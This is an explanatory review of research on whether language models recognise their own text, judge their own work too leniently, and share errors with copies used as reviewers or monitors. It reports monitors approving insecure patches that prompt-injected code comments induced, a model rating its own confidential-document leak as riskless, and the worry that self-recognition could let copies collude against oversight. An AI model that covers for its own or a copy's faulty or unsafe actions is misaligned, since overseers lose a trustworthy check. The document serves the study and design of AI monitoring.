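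Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models could consult their own probabilities. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they recorded the probability each model gave to each sentence and the model's answer when asked which was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no such difference. Comparing probabilities and asking the model both usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the two methods agreed only weakly.

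*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion rests on a null result. If the conclusion is right, the paper suggests, models answer such questions from factual knowledge but generate text from separate, implicit knowledge. A model asked whether it wrote a text would then need to know facts about its own style, and training data collected before its release would contain few of them.

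In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked the model which texts it had written. Its own texts had much lower perplexity than human ones in all four datasets, but its answers barely correlated with perplexity. In most cases, it would have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity.

### Is the text machine-made?

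Studies of this question often report F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-made, with recall, the share of machine-made texts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 machine texts and 1,000 human ones, and flags 600 of the machine texts and 200 of the human ones as machine-written. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%. A detector that flags all 2,000 texts also has an F1 of 67%, but its accuracy is 50%, compared with 70% for the first detector.

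*I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could label texts as human or machine-made. Five of the six scored highest on their own text. On average, a model's F1 was about 7 points higher on its own text than on text by the other five. But the scores on their own text ranged only from 59% to 71%, and by the formula above, labelling every text machine-made would have scored higher than three of the models.

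The case for using a copy is weaker when the question is which model best judges a given text. The three larger models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2-72B, were the best detectors of their own text. But each of the three smaller models was worse at detecting its own text than the larger model from the same family was. Similarly, the large Grover had been the best detector of the medium Grover's articles.

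Yuan and colleagues, five of whom had worked on the earlier study, repeated the test with 15 models, using the same writing prompts and 1,000 human texts. They collected more than 233,000 judgements and compared each model's F1 on its own text with its average on text by other models of the same generation. Four models did significantly better on their own text: MiMo V2.5 Pro (by 8.0 points), Llama 3.3 70B (3.0), Qwen3.6 Max Preview (1.9) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.9). Three did significantly worse: DeepSeek-V3 (by about 11 points), GLM-5.1 (8.4) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.4). The other eight showed no clear difference, and none of the 15 got its highest score on its own text. GPT-4o, which did about 8 points better on its own text in the earlier study, did 1 point worse in this one.

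Some of these differences may be unrelated to self-detection. Llama 3.3's text was the easiest for the 15 detectors on average, so it's not surprising that Llama also did well on it. Claude Opus 4.7's text was the hardest, which makes Claude's small lead more notable.

The detector's model generation mattered far more than whether it was judging its own text. The table gives averages in per cent, and the range in the last column covers text from older and newer generators.

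| Detectors | F1 | Accuracy | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 (2 models) | 22.8 | 52.0 | 13.0 | 82–84 |
| 2024–25 (5 models) | 52.5 | 60.5 | 36.5 | 40–48 |
| 2026 (8 models) | 93.1 | 93.7 | 3.6 | 6–13 |

The oldest models called almost everything human, and the middle group often mistook human text for AI text and the reverse. MiMo had the largest advantage on its own text, with an F1 of 85%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on that text. Gemini was the best detector overall, but it scored 94% on its own text, where GPT-5.5 scored 99%. The human texts are from a public collection that the newest models may have seen in training, which could explain part of the improvement over time. The improvement is still large for models that nobody had trained specifically for the task.

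The models' explanations also suggest that they judge a text much as a human reader would. DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice as signs of a human author, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited the same text's predictable transitions and even tone as signs of a machine.

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a model cannot reliably detect its own outputs. The evidence comes from one small model, Mistral-7B, which wrote the machine answers in one of the paper's two datasets and had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 as a detector. The paper doesn't compare Mistral-7B's performance on its own text with its performance on another model's, so Mistral-7B may be bad at detecting machine text in general, not its own in particular.

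The low end of that range might also be due to how the researchers phrased the question. In the same study, Llama 2 13B at first had an AUROC as low as 0.36, partly because it tended to answer "no" whatever the text. Its AUROC rose to 0.81 after the researchers corrected for the model's bias and asked instead whether a human had written the text. Mistral's result may have a similar cause, and one 7-billion-weight model is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

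### Did this model write it?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries of news articles. Each model saw two summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by a person or another model, and had to pick its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of either GPT model. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate.

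Bai and colleagues got a much more negative result in 2025, when their ten models did no better than chance at picking a text's author from a list. The models usually named the most famous candidates, the GPT and Claude families. These families received 94.0% of the guesses for texts of about 100 words and 97.7% for texts of about 500 words, although they had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

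In the yes-or-no test, average accuracy fell from 82% on the shorter texts to 72% on the longer ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%. A detector that used likelihoods well should have done better on the longer texts.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they often relied instead on the assumption that GPT and Claude were the most advanced models and produced high-quality writing. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released. In another, it leaned towards "no" because it was not certain enough to claim authorship.

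### How the format changes the result

The two studies scored different things. Suppose a model would answer "yes, I wrote this" with a probability of 4% for its own text and 2% for someone else's. Its most likely answer is "no" both times, so researchers who record only that answer would find no self-recognition, while researchers who compare the two probabilities would find some. GPT-4 behaved somewhat like this when Panickssery and colleagues showed it one summary at a time. It almost never claimed a summary, even one it had written, but its confidence still distinguished its own summaries from others to some extent. A forced choice between two texts hides this tendency to answer "no", because the model has to pick one of them.

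A model can also succeed at a forced choice by picking the better text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested this with up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They measured each model's general quality by its Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. When a model had to choose between two texts in an ordinary user message, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it had over the other writer. Models were nearly always right against much weaker writers but did worse than chance against stronger ones. When asked which text was better instead of which was their own, they tended to make the same choices.

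This probably explains part of GPT-4's success in 2024. It was the strongest of the three models, so picking the better summary would often have meant picking its own. Llama 2, the weakest, failed against both GPT models, which fits this explanation. In Bai and colleagues' test, the same habit would lead models to attribute good writing to whichever models they considered best.

Differences in quality don't fully explain the models' accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would distinguish its own text from that of a writer with the same quality rating. When pairs of texts appeared in a user message, the estimate was above 50% in 21 of 23 cases, and clearly so in 17 (some models were counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning). In the hardest format, where a single text appeared as if it were the chatbot's own earlier reply, every estimate was within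 5 percentage points of chance. Some models therefore seem to recognise their own text to some degree, but the study didn't control for length or correctness, which could also help a model identify the author.

A chatbot's apparent ability to recognise its own writing can depend heavily on length. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama3-8b-Instruct could tell its own text from other models' text in three of four datasets, but its answers were often longer. When they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of this ability. It could still tell its own text from human text, so it may have been recognising the general style of chatbots more than its own.

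When Ackerman and Panickssery showed a model one text at a time, the version without post-training did no better than guessing at recognising its own writing in any of the four datasets, while the chat version did better than guessing in three. They suggest that the chat model learned during post-training what its own output looks like.

### Signs of authorship inside the model

A model's activations can contain much more information about a text's origin than its answers do. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They ran each summary through the model that wrote it, averaged the activations from one layer, and trained a simple classifier to separate these averages from those of human summaries. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model, even when the model's input was only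 the summary.

Perplexity did badly under the same conditions, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.52. When the model also saw the original prompt, including the article, the AUROCs were at least 0.97. Perplexity therefore worked well only with the original prompt, which an outside investigator rarely has.

When Ackerman and Panickssery asked a similar Llama model whether it had written single-sentence BBC summaries, it gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own summary than to the human one only 61% of the time. This result is only loosely comparable with that of Ardoin and colleagues' classifier, which learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the chatbot had none. The classifier also only had to separate each model's summaries from human ones, so it may have learned the signs of machine text in general, and another model's activations might have worked just as well.

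Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the part of the model that controls its claims of authorship. They took cases in which Llama3-8b-Instruct had correctly identified both its own text and a human one, and computed the average difference between its activations for the two kinds of text. Adding the resulting vector to the activations in layers 14 to 16 made the model claim essentially any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny having written anything, including its own text. Adding it had no effect on the model's answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question, so the vector doesn't simply make the model agree. Being able to control the model's claims of authorship in this way doesn't mean that its unaltered judgements are accurate.

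*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another mechanism, based on experiments indicating that a model can check text against its earlier activations to distinguish words it intended to write from words someone inserted into its reply. This might help a model recognise its own text within a conversation. But St. Amand and colleagues found that typical accuracy was lower when texts were presented as the model's earlier replies than when they were in a user message, so there is little sign that models use such a check to identify authorship across conversations.

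Training can improve recognition considerably, as Panickssery and colleagues showed by fine-tuning models. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text in one format and found that they generally improved in other formats too. Training on one subject also helped with others on average, though less reliably with code. The same procedure could teach a model to claim another model's text. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, learned to claim text by a Qwen model, and this false recognition also carried over to new formats. The models therefore seem to have learned which style to call their own, which doesn't require special access to how they produced a text.

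The training also made most of the models favour whichever text they had learned to claim as their own, which matters when a model judges its own work. St. Amand and colleagues warn that models might pick up the skill by accident during ordinary post-training on related tasks. If that happened, a model monitoring another copy of itself could recognise the copy's work even though nobody had trained it to, which could make it easier for the two to collude.

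## Does a model judge its own work too leniently?

Developers often have a language model grade answers or review code, and the reviewer is frequently a copy of the model that did the work. The reviewer has to judge whether a text is good, correct or safe, not where it came from. Familiarity with the author's habits doesn't help with that if it makes the reviewer lenient.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Panickssery and colleagues tested for it with the news summaries they had used to study self-recognition. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those by other models or people, one pair at a time, and chose the one they judged better without being told who wrote either.

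Panickssery and colleagues found that, for every pair of models they tested, the rates at which the two models preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If the models had agreed about quality, the total would have been exactly 100%, so for some articles each model must have preferred its own summary. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summary to Llama 2's 80% of the time, and Llama 2 preferred its own to GPT-4's 40% of the time, the total would be 120%. However, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

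They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well the models recognised their own summaries. Self-preference rose with self-recognition, roughly in a straight line. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line. This fits the hypothesis that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In another test, they labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as theirs, but the swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues don't consider the causal link proven, and they had no independent measure of which summary was better.

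A model might also favour its own text without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that models favour any text they find predictable, and that their own text is usually the most predictable. The study used conversations in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which were harder on their own answers.

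Wataoka and colleagues could measure perplexity for six models. Most of these favoured low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the preference was about equally strong whether or not the model had written one of the answers, which suggests that it depends more on how predictable the text is to the model than on who wrote it. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but its perplexities were not available, so this explanation has not been tested on it.

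### When the model's own answer is better

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons. A judge that did not know which answer was GPT-4's, but liked the qualities that usually made GPT-4's answers better, would also make many of its mistakes on the other 278 comparisons.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers. More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and were more often right to do so. Later researchers therefore distinguish legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer is better, from illegitimate self-preference, where it is worse.

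Even a vote for a worse answer doesn't prove bias. Suppose a judge has answered a mathematics question wrongly and now has to compare its answer with a correct one. It picks its own answer half the time. It might favour its own work, or it might be guessing because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that one 45% of the time, only 5 of the original 50 percentage points can be due to self-preference. For each question, they compute

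Δs = s(own worse answer) − s(other model's worse answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the same better alternative.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to the experiments of four earlier papers, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. Over 37,448 comparisons, they attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. With the baseline applied, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own output. The table gives examples, in percentage points.

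| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Left after the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One-sentence news summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 |

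The first row undermines the original evidence. GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written that summary itself than when another model had. But the row covers only 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were worse.

The average of 89.6% is also too reassuring about large models, because it includes judges that were harder on themselves than on others, and these offset the more lenient ones. For Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, about a third of the apparent bias on the knowledge questions remained after the correction. Those two results come from only 50 and 58 wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models tended to show more self-preference even after the correction. Developers are more likely to use a large model as a reviewer than a small one.

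The baseline would be misleading if the other model's wrong answers were easier to reject than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and got similar results.

A reviewer's errors are as harmful to someone relying on it when they come from uncertainty as when they come from bias. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time, whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the cause. Using another model of similar ability would avoid the self-preference, while reducing errors due to uncertainty requires a more capable reviewer or a way to test the answer.

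### Grading against a checklist

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models favor their own output when they grade against precise criteria. In rubric-based grading, the judge answers specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The study used 12 models as both writers and judges, and measured how often each judge marked a criterion as passed when the output had failed it. It then divided the judge's error rate on its own output by its average rate on output from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

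On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code by unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5's ratio could be that high only because it wrongly passed fewer than 5% of unrelated models' failures. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but its few mistakes strongly favoured its own work. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass failing code by GPT-OSS-120B as failing code by unrelated models, which suggests that a close relative can receive some of the same leniency as a copy.

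A strong model's mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other writer at a time, using only tests that both writers' programs had failed. The ratio was still 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the other writer and 12.3 with the largest Qwen model. This control resembles Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, and here a large bias remained after applying it.

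GPT-5's ratio was only 1.5 on simple instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas, and the uncertainty range included 1. On medical conversations, which had more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of five models. The small Gemma 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues also compared the two explanations for self-preference, using nine models with public weights. If predictability alone caused self-preference, a judge would treat its own text and other text of similar perplexity alike. But on the programming problems, the ratio was still 1.5 among the outputs with the lowest perplexity. It was 1.9 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own and 0.7 for those it didn't recognise. This favours the recognition explanation, but models also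 tend to claim authorship of texts they consider good. A judge that mistakes a failing program for a good one might therefore pass it and claim it as its own, without either judgement causing the other.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Replacing a single judge with a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4. Some bias remained, partly because the models sometimes made the same mistakes. Making GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer didn't reduce self-preference.

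Hiding which model wrote an answer seems to do little to reduce a model's leniency toward its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced this effect.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed a small Llama model's activations while it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They computed the average difference between the activations in biased and unbiased judgements and added it as a correction. This reversed 97% of the votes in which the model had wrongly preferred its own summary, while a written warning about self-preference reversed none. But the correction also reversed about 90% of the votes in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. It seems to have done more to make the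 model vote against its own summaries than to improve its judgement.

### Self-attribution bias

In these experiments, the judge usually saw the work in a new conversation. Many coding tools instead ask a model to check its work in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested how this affects ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

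Self-preference concerns how a model treats its own work compared with other work. To measure self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues kept the action being rated the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline format, the action was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

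When models rated their own software repairs, the AUROC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means a broken repair outranked a working one in about 1 of 100 random pairs in a new conversation, 8 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for broken repairs than for working ones, so raising the pass mark by a fixed amount would not fully correct the problem.

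Another test used prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads change its behavior. The researchers put instructions to write insecure code in software comments that appeared to come from the maintainers. They kept only the cases where the model had followed these instructions, so every patch in the test contained a security flaw. In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch.

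The ratings changed most in a simulated office where the model could send emails. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length didn't consistently reduce the bias in a test of code safety.

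The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Across pairs of models, ratings rose most when a model judged its own code, and often barely changed when the researchers inserted another model's code as if it were the judge's earlier reply. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished GPT-5's working repairs from its broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. When the researchers inserted essays that the judge had not written, three of the ten models became more lenient and seven became stricter.

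Developers usually test monitors by running each one on the same fixed set of good and bad actions. Most of those actions come from other models or people, so the test could miss a bias that appears only when a monitor judges its own actions.

The cause of self-attribution bias is unknown. St. Amand and colleagues found that models could barely identify their own text when it appeared as an earlier reply, so the leniency may not depend on a model being able to say which text is its own. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend decisions they have already made, but their experiments don't show that the same process causes it in language models.

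### Telling the model that it is the author

Simply telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. They showed the judge insecure patches in a new conversation and either told it that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. A model's average ratings under these conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale.

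Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that such labels do matter. They had ten models each choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The models then rated these selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The wording of the ideas was fixed, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because each model chose certain ideas more often than other models did.

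Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The difference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each quality assessed. They then labelled the selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label produced ratings 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale, regardless of which model had made the selection. Six models raised their ratings for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's.

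The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a difference of 0.43 on a 7-point scale is proportionally about as large as the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues considered small. The task may also matter, since an insecure patch has a flaw that the judge can find, while a story idea has no correct rating. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and slightly lowered the rating for feasibility. Developers should still leave the label out, since it gives the judge no useful information about quality.

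### Reviewing in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues conclude that developers can avoid self-attribution bias fairly easily by moving the action and its transcript to a new conversation. The reviewer can be an exact copy of the model that produced the work, because the higher AUROC was achieved with the same weights on the same kind of work. Asking the model to check its work in the original conversation can take less compute, since it has already processed the text, but makes the review less reliable.

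The software repairs provide the best support for this advice, because each project's own tests showed which repairs worked, and judged against those results the fresh ratings were more accurate as well as stricter. In the office simulation, the researchers could measure only how the ratings changed. Khullar and colleagues also studied only short tasks, not agents that work through long conversations or systems that summarise earlier steps to save space. They had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action in a situation the researchers had not arranged.

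A fresh context also may not remove self-preference. Khullar and colleagues used the rating in a new conversation as their neutral reference, so a bias that was also present there would not count as self-attribution bias. GPT-5 was lenient towards its own failing programs in that kind of review, where the judge received the work as material supplied by a user. A separate copy can therefore review work much better than the instance that wrote it and still favour that instance's work.

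*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh reviews more directly and found weaker results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and reviewed them under four conditions. The table shows the F1 scores and the share of errors found, in per cent.

| Review | F1 | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6 | 27.1 |
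| Same session, one review | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8 | 21.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 | 22.7 |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single review. An earlier version of the paper had reported a significant advantage over both. Song later excluded one single-review run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had produced the results file. Without that run, the advantage over a single review was no longer significant.

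The experiment has other weaknesses. Reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English, so language may explain part of the difference. The planted errors may also hide self-attribution bias, because the model did not make them while doing the work. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest for work the model had actually produced, so a test using errors the model made itself might show a larger benefit from reviewing in a new session.

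A review may also help less if the model already checked its work carefully while writing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each reviewed their own draft programs. The review helped Codex but not Claude, and the paper's most plausible explanation is that Claude had already done more checking while writing. The paper also describes cases where a reviewer from the same model broke working code by tidying up a delicate part of it.

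## Do copies miss the same mistakes?

A copy that reviews strictly and reports everything it finds can still be a poor check, because it lacks whatever knowledge the author lacked. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a library function returns sorted results. It may write code that depends on that order, and a copy with the same false belief will approve the code. Starting a new conversation doesn't help, because the error is in the weights.

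### How agreement hides errors

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the second flags the first one's answer only when its own differs. The table shows how often each outcome occurs both when their errors are independent and when they agree on 90% of the questions.

| Outcome | Independent errors | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
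| Only the first wrong | 16% | 5% |
| Only the second wrong | 16% | 5% |

The first model is wrong on 20% of questions in both cases. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model catches 80% of the first model's errors (16 of the 20 percentage points). If the models agree 90% of the time, it catches 25% (5 of the 20), although it is just as accurate. A copy that always gave the same answers would catch none of them. Half of the flags are false alarms in both cases, so someone who checked only the flagged answers would find the second model equally reliable in both.

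Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models with 80% accuracy agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of yes-or-no questions. Chance-corrected agreement measures how much of the remaining 32% the models also agree on:

(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. When two models are equally accurate, as here, this number equals the correlation between their errors, which some studies report instead.

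### Stronger models make more similar errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions. The original measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores confidence, so two models that give "yes" probabilities of 51% and 49% count as disagreeing, although they are nearly identical. The new measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the same formula but defines observed agreement as the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For one question, this is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over all the options.

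The expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If both models are 80% accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, because two wrong answers would match only a third of the time. An observed agreement of 90% would then give a CAPA of 0.71.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on MMLU-Pro, which has hard questions from 14 fields, and Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, so strong models failing only on the hardest questions probably doesn't fully explain the trend.

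*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a second large study, found the same trend. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was higher for models that shared a developer or an underlying architecture, and for more accurate models, even when they shared neither. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

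The pattern holds for models released in 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that chose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At those rates, a second judge would disagree with only about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. By the study's formula, the three judges supplied as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

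Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the labels. When a label is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong, and a few bad labels can add a lot to the overlap when the models make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly changing up to 10% of the labels for ten weaker judges, and the correlation hardly changed. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the cases, so the test doesn't show whether bad labels matter for the strongest models.

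Choosing a model from another company reduces the overlap in errors only slightly, if at all. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a somewhat larger difference among 15 models, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. Leading judges shared far fewer errors with small open models (0.07), but those models were right only about 66% of the time. Adding five of them to six leading judges doubled the independent evidence, but the majority vote of all eleven was less accurate (91.5%) than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

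Adding more reviewers also has limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Effects on judging and training

A judge that makes the same errors as another model can appear to favour it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice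 version (51% against 41%). After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference would produce the same result if it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, because every shared mistake was counted as correct. Self-preference would inflate the scores further.

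Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a task and then trained a larger one on the small model's answers. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the small model. The larger model gained more when the two models had initially made different errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

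Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the small model had. The researchers looked at questions that the small model got right but the larger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the larger model got 42% of these right. A copy used as the teacher would have no extra knowledge to pass on. These results are correlations, however, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

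### When checking is easier than producing

In the 80% example, the reviewer answers each question again from scratch, but many answers can be checked without doing that. Filling in a Sudoku grid is hard, but checking a completed one only requires looking at each row, column and box. A model could fail to solve the puzzle and still check solutions perfectly, in which case its copy would be a good reviewer despite having the same weaknesses.

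In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem to measure how much checking answers helps. They defined a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 15 percentage points. If the verifier also accepted 80% of the wrong answers, the gain would be zero.

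Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a model in another family. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to those of the model it was checking. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and least with factual questions, where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

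Asking a model to check its own answer may also help little because newer models already check their work while writing, as Claude seemed to do with its draft programs. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

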